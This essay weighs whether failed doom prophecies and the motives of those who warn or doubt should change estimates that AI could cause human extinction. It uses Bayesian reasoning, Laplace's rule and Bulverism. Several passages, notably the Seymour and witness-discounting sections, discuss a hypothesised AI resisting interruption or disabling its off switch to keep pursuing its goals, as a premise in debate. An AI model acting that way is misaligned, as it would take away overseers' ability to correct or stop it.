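The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He also wrote that starvation might cut the world's population to about 1.5 billion by 1985, according to The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that the death rate instead fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, while the population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion.

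When Paul Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times described his predictions as premature. Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) questions that description, since famine is now rare and nearly always results from war or bad economic policy. It says his reputation survived because the Malthusian fear that population will outgrow the food supply is seductive. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* is less critical, calling the warnings overstated but plausible at the time because other eminent scientists had said similar things.

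Ehrlich had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve whatever crash programmes anyone started. Better farming may have averted the famines, since the food available per person has risen by more than a third since the 1960s, but that doesn't excuse a prediction that no such effort would prevent them. He was wrong about raw materials too. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in real terms ten years later. Their combined price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

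Ehrlich's false alarm did harm because it helped persuade governments and international bodies to take up population control. The Los Angeles Times column cites reporting that millions of people in countries such as Mexico, Peru and Bangladesh were sterilised, often by coercion. In December, Demsas (2026) attacked a scientific journal for praising Ehrlich as a visionary without mentioning that he had wanted to press India into sterilising men.

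### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the theory that soot from burning cities would rise above the rain, block sunlight for years and cause a worldwide famine. Landau-Taylor says that scientists who openly hoped to frighten world leaders invented the models, and that the models have predicted poorly since. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War was predicted to reach the stratosphere, but it did not. Smoke from Canadian wildfires did reach it in 2017, but cleared faster than the models implied.

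Those observations are relevant, but climate scientists who defend the theory draw a different lesson from the 2017 fires. The smoke kept rising for weeks because sunlight warmed the soot in it, and the theory depends on that process. In 2022 a group that included Alan Robock, a longtime proponent of the theory, estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan, had found that far less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. The dispute is still open, so Landau-Taylor is too quick to treat the theory as discredited.

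He also counts it as a failed prediction of doom, which is a mistake even if the models are poor. The theory describes what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Ten mild winters wouldn't disprove an engineer's claim that a roof will collapse under a metre of snow.

### Wrong, averted or undecided

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. In a NASA simulation of a world without that agreement, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

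Ozone depletion is the clearest case of an alarm that was justified and led people to prevent the worst of the harm. Landau-Taylor lists the replacement of ozone-depleting gases among industry's solutions to environmental problems. He says that the normal operation of industry could deal with pollution, but he also reports that most wealthy countries made the necessary equipment compulsory during the 1970s. Companies installed it partly because the law required it, and pressure from alarmed voters contributed to those laws.

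People easily forget that a predicted disaster may not have happened because someone prevented it. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complains that those who deny climate change cite ozone and the Y2K bug as disasters that experts warned about but that never happened. The Y2K bug was a flaw in computers that stored years as two digits, which might have made them fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years fixing it. But another reader recalls that about half of small businesses did nothing and that surprisingly little went wrong for them. Saying that a disaster was averted requires some evidence that it would otherwise have happened, and there is plenty for ozone but much less for Y2K.

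| Prediction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The next war will wipe out European civilisation | Wrong | The war came and civilisation survived |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Wrong | Death rates fell |
| Industry will exhaust its raw materials | Wrong so far | Metals and fuels are more plentiful |
| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable | Exaggerated, and partly averted | Laws and new equipment cut emissions |
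| Spray-can gases will wreck the ozone layer | Averted | Governments phased them out |
| Nuclear war will end civilisation, by blast, fallout or winter | Not yet decided | No such war has happened |
| Warming will make the planet uninhabitable | Not yet decided | Early dates have passed, but warming continues |

Only three of the eight fears on Landau-Taylor's list, counting the three nuclear ones separately, were clearly wrong. The averted cases are a particularly bad reason to ignore a new warning, because people who took the earlier warnings seriously helped prevent those disasters.

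### The coffeepocalypse

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered a cruder version of the argument in 2024. Someone had posted a long thread about rulers who once feared coffee, and concluded that fears about AI would prove just as silly. Alexander called this the coffeepocalypse argument and compared it to claiming that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

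One failed prediction of doom shows only that such predictions sometimes fail. A longer list is not much better evidence if its compiler went looking for failures. Suppose history contains a hundred warnings of disaster. A determined sceptic could find eight false ones as easily if 50 were false as if 92 were. The list is about equally likely in either case, so it gives almost no evidence about which is true, unless the compiler chose the cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out.

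Alexander cites tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin as cases on the other side. People worried too little about them, and a great many died. Dangers that nobody mentioned can't show how often warnings come true, though they do show that an absence of alarm doesn't guarantee safety. Leaded petrol is a better example than he makes it, because doctors did warn about it in the 1920s and were right.

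Alexander doubts that anyone could show whether false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. He also admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story proves only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible. The coffee example may not even be a false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that coffee houses helped bring about at least two.

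Landau-Taylor's version is better than the coffee thread because he more or less has a rule, which is to count predictions of technological doom that the public widely believed. But whether a fear was popular and whether it has failed are both matters of judgment. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis, gives a similar list of false alarms and also concludes that AI is the latest. The two sceptics disagree, however, about the biggest item on the list, nuclear war. Lewis treats it as the only real existential threat that technology has ever posed, while Landau-Taylor counts it as several of his failed predictions.

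### What survivors cannot observe

No prediction of human extinction has ever come true, but if one had, nobody would be left to record it. The blogger Cold Button Issues concludes in *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* that the failures should not reassure anyone, and that for all we know doomsday preachers may be very good at their job.

The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroids and giant volcanoes. In one of its examples, a giant eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Imagine 200 planets like Earth. Eruptions happen on 100 of them, and people survive on ten of those, as well as on all 100 planets without an eruption. Of the 110 planets that still have people, only ten, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past.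 Judging by history alone, the survivors would underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence that the survivors are alive. Long survival is more likely where deadly events are rare, and he argues that this cancels out the bias. He compares long survival to seeing a coin land tails a thousand times in a row. The chance of heads is probably a little above zero, but anyone watching should be confident that it is low.

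Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. If each of eight scares had had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have survived all eight only once in 256 times. If each had had a 1 percent chance, it would have survived 92 percent of the time. Survival therefore favours the 1 percent estimate over the 50 percent one by about 236 to 1. But with a 0.1 percent chance each, humanity would have survived 99 percent of the time, which is little different from 92. Surviving eight scares is good evidence that popular scares are not usually fatal, but almost no evidence about whether the next one has a 1 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone.

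Survivor bias also accounts for less of the record than Cold Button Issues supposes, because many famous prophets of doom did not predict extinction. Baldwin feared for European civilisation, and Ehrlich's worst case left 1.5 billion people alive, so either prediction could have come true and still left many witnesses.

Catastrophes short of extinction leave survivors, so warnings about them can prove right as well as wrong, though scoring them still takes judgment. CSIS lists as a false alarm a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, because Covid killed 7 million in three years. But that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in the first two years, which makes the prediction look nearly right.

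### Putting a number on the record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. The rule starts by assuming that every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If it has never happened, the chance is 1/(n + 2).

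The second formula comes from averaging over all values, from 0 to 1, of the unknown chance of success, p. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1). The probability of n failures followed by a success is p(1 − p)^n, which averages 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives 1/(n + 2).

If all eight of Landau-Taylor's popular dooms count as failed predictions, they give the ninth a 10 percent chance of coming true. Choosing the cases differently would change that estimate.

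| Cases counted | Came true | Failed | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three that were clearly wrong | 0 | 3 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Four broad fears: interwar weapons, nuclear war, industry and population, warming | 0 | 4 | 1/6 = 17% |
| All eight popular dooms | 0 | 8 | 1/10 = 10% |
| Those eight and five that never caught on | 0 | 13 | 1/15 = 7% |
| A hundred prophecies, religious ones included | 0 | 100 | 1/102 = 1% |
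| The eight, and three disasters that Alexander says people foretold | 3 | 8 | 4/13 = 31% |

The five that never caught on include engineered pandemics and tiny self-copying machines, though it is surely too early to call the prediction about pandemics a failure. The last row concerns a different question from the others, because Alexander's three cases (the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS) killed millions without threatening everyone. One of his readers also mentions an acquaintance who would say nobody predicted them early enough to count.

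The 10 percent comes almost entirely from the starting point in Laplace's rule, so it doesn't measure the danger from AI. With no cases at all, the rule gives 50 percent, which is an absurd starting point for the end of the world, and eight failures are too few to offset it. If a reader started at 1 percent instead, and held that view as firmly as if it rested on about a hundred earlier cases, the eight failures would lower her estimate only to 1 in 108, or 0.93 percent.

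The rule also assumes that the predictions were independent and equally likely to come true. But Ehrlich promoted the fears of overpopulation, exhausted resources and nuclear winter, so one man's bad judgment may have caused several of the failures. AI also has little in common with a shortage of chromium. An insurer who knows only that a driver is 19 will charge the average for 19-year-olds, but should change the price after seeing him drive. Similarly, someone who starts with an estimate based on the record should adjust it after examining the three premises of the loss-of-control argument and the evidence for each. The record is most useful to someone who hasn't looked at them yet.

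Even the lowest figure in the table is too large to ignore. One percent of 8.3 billion people is 83 million, roughly the number who died in the Second World War, and few people would board an aeroplane with a one in a hundred chance of crashing. Alexander warns that multiplying ever smaller chances by ever larger disasters leads to strange conclusions, and that nobody has a good theory of where to stop. One in a hundred is much too large a chance to raise that problem, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

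How much to do about such a chance depends on how much harm the precautions would do if the alarm is false. Letting outside evaluators into AI companies, as Amodei proposes, would waste some money. A permanent ban on advanced AI could deprive the world of medicines and much else. Governments sterilised people to prevent a famine that never came, and those people suffered far greater harm than either measure would cause.

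## Explaining beliefs about AI by motive and temperament

Landau-Taylor attributes the popularity of AI extinction warnings to what the public wants to hear. Other critics ask what the people who issue the warnings gain from them, or what in their lives makes them expect the worst. People who accept the extinction claim explain their critics' doubts in much the same way. Explanations like these are easy to invent, so each one needs a prediction that could turn out false.

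### Money and careers

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, lists incentives for raising alarm about AI. A company that calls AI dangerous can press governments to burden its competitors with rules. It can also present its own product as the safe one and interest investors, since a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Ng thinks careers can also encourage alarm, as when someone makes a mild remark about danger, gets attention for it, says something stronger, and then feels bound to stay consistent.

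In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us can't understand. Journalists therefore assume that people who build AI must know whether it will kill us, and few asked what Coxon's claims were based on. Ball thinks the companies now believe the myth themselves.

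Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, says that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, though he grants that the danger may also be real. This claim is hard to dispute, but it fits any warning, so it can't show which warnings to distrust. A testable version is that people warn because they profit. If that were true, people with money at stake would warn more than others, and companies would warn less once they had sold their shares.

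Some cases fit an explanation by motive well. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and little happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. The same column cites research going back to the 1940s that found that admitting a weakness can make an argument more persuasive, especially to sceptics.

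In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model skilled at finding flaws in software, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and that OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own. Anthropic's warning was good publicity, but it was also at least partly true. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

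It is also doubtful that fear sells AI to the public. Fast Company cites an NBC poll from March in which 57 percent of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Investors may react differently, since they can fear a technology and still want a share of its profits.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects the cases that fit the commercial explanation worst. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before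 either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so his company can't have been the original cause of his belief.

These cases show that people can come to believe the extinction claim without a company's money. They do less to weaken Ng's point about attention, which doesn't depend on owning shares. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. Amodei's 2013 conversation also doesn't explain why he chose to publish an essay in September 2026, with a share sale approaching.

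The survey isn't fully independent either. AI Impacts, which ran it, has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. According to Scientific American, the movement increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

Field asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, so industry was slightly less worried, the opposite of what the commercial explanation predicts. However, fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and ordinary engineers may have different incentives from chief executives. Safety researchers averaged 1.57. Their jobs depend on there being a danger, but many presumably chose those jobs because they were already worried.

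Overall, money explains the timing and volume of companies' warnings better than it explains why so many people outside the companies agree with them.

### Distress

In mid-2025 a writer called Valentine posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. Valentine suggests that many very clever people were hurt as infants, before they had words or a notion of other people, and that the pain still affects how they see the world. The only way they can cry for help is to describe the world as horrifying. Others with the same kind of pain agree that it is, but nobody comforts them for the original hurt, so their descriptions become more desperate.

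The evidence is mostly personal. Valentine recalls parties in the 2010s where conversation often drifted to subjects such as infinite torture. At a retreat, he tried to explain how humanity was ignoring its real problems, and he began to cry when a man who didn't follow all of it offered him a hug.

He isn't sure that his theory is right, and he accepts that the concern about AI is real. He proposes reconsidering in January 2028. If the theory is correct, by then the situation will seem even more dire, no disaster will have happened, and people will find reasons to carry on as before. But a slowly growing danger would look the same. One reader replied that most people in the field don't expect anything terrible by 2028 anyway.

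A better test would be to follow people who receive treatment for anxiety. If distress is producing their estimates, successful treatment should lower their p(doom) even if they learn nothing new about AI. A correlation between anxiety and p(doom) wouldn't show that distress produces the estimates, because someone who expects everyone to die has a good reason to be anxious.

The theory also has to explain why childhood pain would distort researchers' judgement about extinction without ruining the rest of their work. That is possible, since failed experiments reveal errors in their other work but not in a forecast of extinction. But it is a lot to assume about thousands of people, and Valentine offers no data on anyone's childhood.

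### A religious pattern

In Vox's *Silicon Valley's vision for AI* (2023), Sigal Samuel argued that much of the excitement about superintelligence consists of recycled religious ideas. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) quotes her description of a technology that guarantees salvation if it goes well and brings doom if it goes badly. In a remark quoted by Christianity Today, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, similarly suspected that much of the enthusiasm for human-level AI comes from "misplaced religious impulses" in people who grew up in a secular culture.

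The philosopher Émile Torres, who grew up evangelical and later joined the movement to transcend human limits through technology, lists more parallels with religion in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). The moment when AI surpasses people resembles the Rapture, an AI apocalypse resembles the final judgement, and freezing one's body offers a chance of resurrection. Another Religion News Service article suggests that people may want to believe in doom because talk of the end times can reassure believers that the God whose side they are on is powerful.

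The evidence here is a resemblance, and resemblances are easy to find. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker to quit or die also offers salvation, threatens doom and demands a change of life, but the doctor is right. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects that Torres's account ignores the parts of AI's history that don't fit it.

If the belief meets a religious need, it should be more common among people who lost a childhood faith than among lifelong atheists who know as much about AI. Believers should also be slow to change their minds when the evidence changes. Yudkowsky is an awkward case for the religious explanation because he first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence and came to fear it after studying the subject. Samuel describes this change in a later Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*.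 A critic could call it a conversion, but then almost any change of mind would fit the explanation.

In the later essay, Samuel compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. She found Yudkowsky and Soares compelling while she read them, then found their opponents compelling, and could hardly hold both views in mind at once. She concludes that each side has a worldview whose assumptions, evidence and values support one another so well that a faulty part is hard to notice. This applies equally to people who expect AI to be a normal technology like electricity. She advises taking each story apart and checking the pieces, which is also how one would check an argument, so the essay's title is harsher than the method it recommends.

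### Loyalty to a group

People risk losing the respect of their friends, colleagues or employer if they doubt the extinction claim when everyone around them accepts it, or accept it when everyone around them laughs at it.

People who attribute beliefs about AI to group loyalty point out that opinions tend to cluster. Field found that experts who expected AI systems to remain tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. But those opinions support one another logically, so a person could reach all of them without a group's influence. Agreement on matters unrelated to AI would be better evidence of loyalty. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in October's poll on extinction is probably an example, because neither party's principles settle whether AI will kill everyone.

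After the attack on Altman's house, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult". The writer Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the social circle he meant, told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, for instance by working at Anthropic. A group that tolerates such a serious disagreement doesn't enforce much obedience, though its members mostly agree that there is a danger and disagree about what to do.

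People who leave a social circle that shares a belief about AI provide a good test of whether loyalty sustains that belief. Newcomers hear new arguments and make new friends at the same time, so either could change their minds. Someone who moves away because of a spouse's job still knows the arguments but no longer has those friends around, so the belief should weaken if loyalty was sustaining it.

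Torres left the group on bad terms and still thinks the race to build superintelligence would end in human extinction. Torres says that even in the best case, machines or altered humans would displace and eliminate our species. Torres is only one person and has different reasons from Yudkowsky, but loyalty to the group can't be one of them.

### Why people might not believe it

**Avoiding frightening thoughts.** People can get rid of a frightening thought by deciding that it is false. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, reminds readers of Yudkowsky and Soares that "we have every incentive to disbelieve them". If avoidance were strong, the most frightening version of a warning should persuade least, but Roniger's fear article raised people's estimates more than her hopeful one did. Avoidance may still affect people who have to live with the thought for years,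 which a short survey can't measure.

Some researchers may keep quiet about extinction because they fear looking strange. Imagine a young researcher who has prepared a talk that mentions extinction. Two eminent speakers before her dismiss the idea, so she skips those slides. If many people behave as she does, they should express more worry in confidential surveys than in public, and the difference should shrink as the subject becomes respectable. There is some evidence for this. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction in both 2016 and 2023, but large numbers of prominent researchers didn't sign a public statement about it until 2023. Embarrassment explains why people stay silent better than it explains why they disbelieve, since the young researcher hasn't changed her mind. But her audience may conclude that nobody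 in the field is worried.

**Money from building AI.** Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Ng openly favours open-source AI, which safety laws might restrict. If money causes such views, people should become less worried after they join an AI company or receive shares in one. Surveying the same researchers before and after they change jobs could test this.

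However, someone can be paid to build AI and still believe it might cause extinction. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, describes the usual justification: if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. An engineer who accepts this argument can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and keep working on AI.

Critics of the warnings attribute Amodei's alarm to financial motives, and their opponents say the same of LeCun's calm. Both explanations could be right, because the two men run different companies and may profit from different opinions. But someone who decides how money influenced an opinion only after hearing it has not predicted that opinion.

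Most days resemble the day before, so people expect the future to resemble the past. Other habits of mind could also make them doubt warnings of extinction. People tend to think they are less likely than their peers to have a car accident or a divorce, and to overestimate their control over events. They also grow fonder of things they see often, which could make developers too trusting of a system they have worked with for months. Many experiments have found evidence of these tendencies, but they don't show how much the tendencies affect anyone's view of extinction.

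Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5 percent. About three-quarters said 1 percent or more, so few people find extinction unthinkable. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30 percent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. In a separate experiment, the researchers first asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to deserve that priority. This lowered the chance of human extinction they required from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, yet they ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other issues much as before. A sense of normality therefore seems to keep people from changing their priorities more than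 it lowers their estimates of the risk.

People may reject warnings of AI extinction because they find normality comforting or because they want to avoid fear. Researchers could separate these motives by also asking about an equally strange but pleasant prediction, such as AI ending ageing. People who find normality comforting should reject both predictions, while people who are avoiding fear should reject only extinction.

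### Bulverism

The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for the habit, which he saw everywhere, of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to make the mistake. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says this only because he is a man, and Ezekiel concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

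Lewis's own example is a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to check his arithmetic, not study his character. It makes sense to ask what caused the mistake only if the arithmetic is wrong. Futility Closet (2023) quotes Lewis as saying, "You must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) includes his remark that a Bulverist attributes his own beliefs to reasons and his opponent's only to causes.

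A clear example is an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, which likens the AI apocalypse to earlier ones and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Even if the anxieties exist, they don't show that any step in the argument behind the warnings is wrong. Ng comes close to the same mistake when he assumes that the dangers are unrealistic, but he adds that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance should carry the most weight.

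Seymour accuses the industry of hype, but he also addresses the argument itself. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, then argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. He says that what researchers call its goals are only regularities in its output, so they can't cause it to form new goals such as staying switched on. He is disputing the first premise of the loss-of-control argument, and readers can assess his objection without considering anyone's motives. The objection isn't decisive, because a system that behaves as if it had a goal may still resist interruption.

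People who accept the extinction claim commit Bulverism when they attribute a sceptic's doubts to his salary before answering those doubts. Shariatmadari's remark about incentives is more useful because he asks readers to check their own reasoning.

### Discounting a witness

Lewis's rule works for claims that anyone can check, such as a sum, but often readers have only a person's word. When Coxon reports that executives are privately afraid, readers can't check what the executives think, so it is reasonable to ask at once whether he has a motive to exaggerate.

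A person's motive matters because it affects how likely they would be to issue a warning if there were no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system is dangerous. The table uses invented figures to show how much a warning should raise her estimate, depending on who gives it.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
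|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent expert | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| An expert whose company gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Someone who would warn whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| An expert who loses money by warning | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

The motive to exaggerate lowers her estimate from 25 percent to 14, and in the extreme case to 10, where it began. It can't lower the estimate further unless the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. In the last row, a financial interest makes the warning more persuasive because the speaker had a reason to keep quiet and warned anyway. Admiration for Coxon and Kokotajlo is sensible to that extent, though the 5 percent in the table assumes that such people are seldom mistaken.

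The strength of an argument that readers can inspect doesn't depend on who makes it. Hinton's argument that survival helps with most goals, for example, is as strong when a salesman makes it as when a professor does. A reader can dispute it by arguing that an agent would rarely gain by disabling its off switch, but the salesman's commission isn't a reason to reject it.

Sceptics' arguments should not be dismissed because of their motives either. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a 2025 essay by the founders of an AI company, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory and parables instead of evidence. The founders have an obvious interest in the matter, but anyone can check their claim by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

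Most real arguments fall between these extremes. Few readers can check every technical step, and a speaker chooses which facts to mention. An estate agent may describe a house accurately but leave out the railway line behind it. A motive is therefore a good reason to look for omissions, as Gefter did with the captcha story. Any omission readers find weakens the argument, but if they search thoroughly and find none, the motive no longer counts for much.

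### Whether the two sides cancel out

Both sides have motives. Ignoring those motives and treating the two sides as equally credible would be right only if their testimony was equally strong to begin with and the motives weakened it equally.

Suppose that, taken at face value, expert warnings multiply the odds a reader gives to extinction by 4 and expert reassurances divide them by 4, so the two cancel. They still cancel if she discounts both for the experts' motives and lowers each factor to 2. But if she lowers the factor for warnings to 2 and the factor for reassurances only to 3, the odds shrink by a third, and an initial estimate of 10 percent should fall to about 7 percent. If she reverses the discounts, it should rise to about 14 percent.

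Nobody has measured how much each side's views should be discounted for bias, and there is little reason to expect the amounts to be equal. Many more people earn a living by building AI than by warning about it, and almost everyone finds it comforting to believe that life will go on as normal. Childhood distress or the need for a substitute for religion could affect only a much smaller group. But that group wrote many of the best-known arguments that AI will cause extinction, so a bias among a few people could have had a large influence on the debate.

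The social risk of each view also changes over time. In 2016 a researcher risked looking strange by talking about extinction. At Anthropic in late 2026, after Coxon resigned and the company's head of alignment publicly supported him, calling the danger nonsense may take more courage than warning about it.

Discounting each witness separately is therefore better than assuming that the two sides cancel out. If they did cancel exactly, the reader's estimate would return to what it was before she heard from any of them, which could be far from 50 percent.

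## When a claim's appeal is evidence about its truth

Readers can weigh a claim's appeal as they weigh a witness's motives. If the claim attracts or frightens many people, they can ask how likely this reaction would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

### Three calculations from 10 percent

Bayes' rule turns those two answers into a new estimate. In its odds form, the rule is:

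new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true and then learns that it has wide appeal. If the probability of wide appeal is 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, or about 14 percent. If the two probabilities are equal, her estimate stays at 10 percent. If the probability is 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, the ratio is two-thirds and her estimate falls to about 7 percent. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of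 anything about AI.

| Chance of wide appeal if true | Chance of wide appeal if false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the claim has wide appeal | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| 75% | 75% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 7% | 31% |

The last column can be used to check whether someone is reasoning consistently. A campaigner who thinks that public fear supports the extinction claim has to accept that public calm would count against it. He can't take fearful polls as proof that people have understood the danger if he would have put calm polls down to people not noticing it. Likewise, a sceptic who finds the claim's popularity suspicious has to accept that unpopularity would have counted in its favour. With the numbers in the bottom row, he should have thought the claim more than four times as likely if hardly anyone had been drawn to it.

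Most people who argue about a claim's appeal mention only how likely that appeal would be if the claim were true, or only how likely it would be if the claim were false. For example, someone who says that people would fall for a story about murderous machines even if it were false has given a reason to think the second probability is high. But people would presumably also be frightened if murderous machines were on the way. The remark counts against the story only if fear would be less likely if the story were true than if it were false.

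People can also easily confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 57 percent of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8 percent of Americans in that age group died that year. Similarly, even if most true warnings of catastrophe are frightening, it doesn't follow that most frightening warnings are true.

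Polls can't supply the two probabilities. Meierding applied Bayes' theorem to an ancient argument that widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists. He concluded that the argument is valid as inductive reasoning, and expected better worldwide polling to show that it is sound. But polling can only show how many people believe in God. A reader would still have to judge how many would believe if there were no God. Politico's poll about AI destroying humanity has the same limitation, because it can't show how people would answer if AI were harmless.

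Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Some of these people would probably have found an AI apocalypse believable whether or not one was coming, which is a reason to treat the public's belief as weaker evidence that one is.

### How selection can make appeal count against a claim

False claims could be more appealing than true ones because their authors don't have to keep to the facts. Even if true and false claims start out equally appealing, appeal can still count against a claim because people mostly hear about claims that have spread.

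For example, a restaurant that has lasted twenty years in a back alley probably serves good food, since passing trade can't have kept it open. One beside a cathedral may have lasted because of its location. So among restaurants that survive, a good location is a mild reason to expect worse food, even if location and cooking were unrelated when the restaurants opened.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. Half of each group is appealing. Good evidence exists for 80 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, and these rates are the same for appealing and unappealing claims. A claim spreads if it is appealing or has good evidence, or both.

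| Kind of claim | True | False | Share true | Spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing, good evidence | 40 | 45 | 47% | Yes |
| Appealing, poor evidence | 10 | 405 | 2% | Yes |
| Unappealing, good evidence | 40 | 45 | 47% | Yes |
| Unappealing, poor evidence | 10 | 405 | 2% | No |

All 500 appealing claims spread, and 50 of them (10 percent) are true. Only 85 unappealing claims spread, but 40 of them (47 percent) are true. Someone who hears one widely repeated claim of each kind, and knows nothing else about them, should therefore put more trust in the unappealing one.

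Ten percent of the appealing claims are true, the same share as in the whole thousand. They are less likely to be true only in comparison with the dull claims that spread. In this model a dull claim can't spread without good evidence, so its popularity is a sign that it's true, whereas an appealing claim would have spread anyway. A reader who initially gave a claim a 10 percent chance of being true has no reason to lower that estimate just because the claim is exciting.

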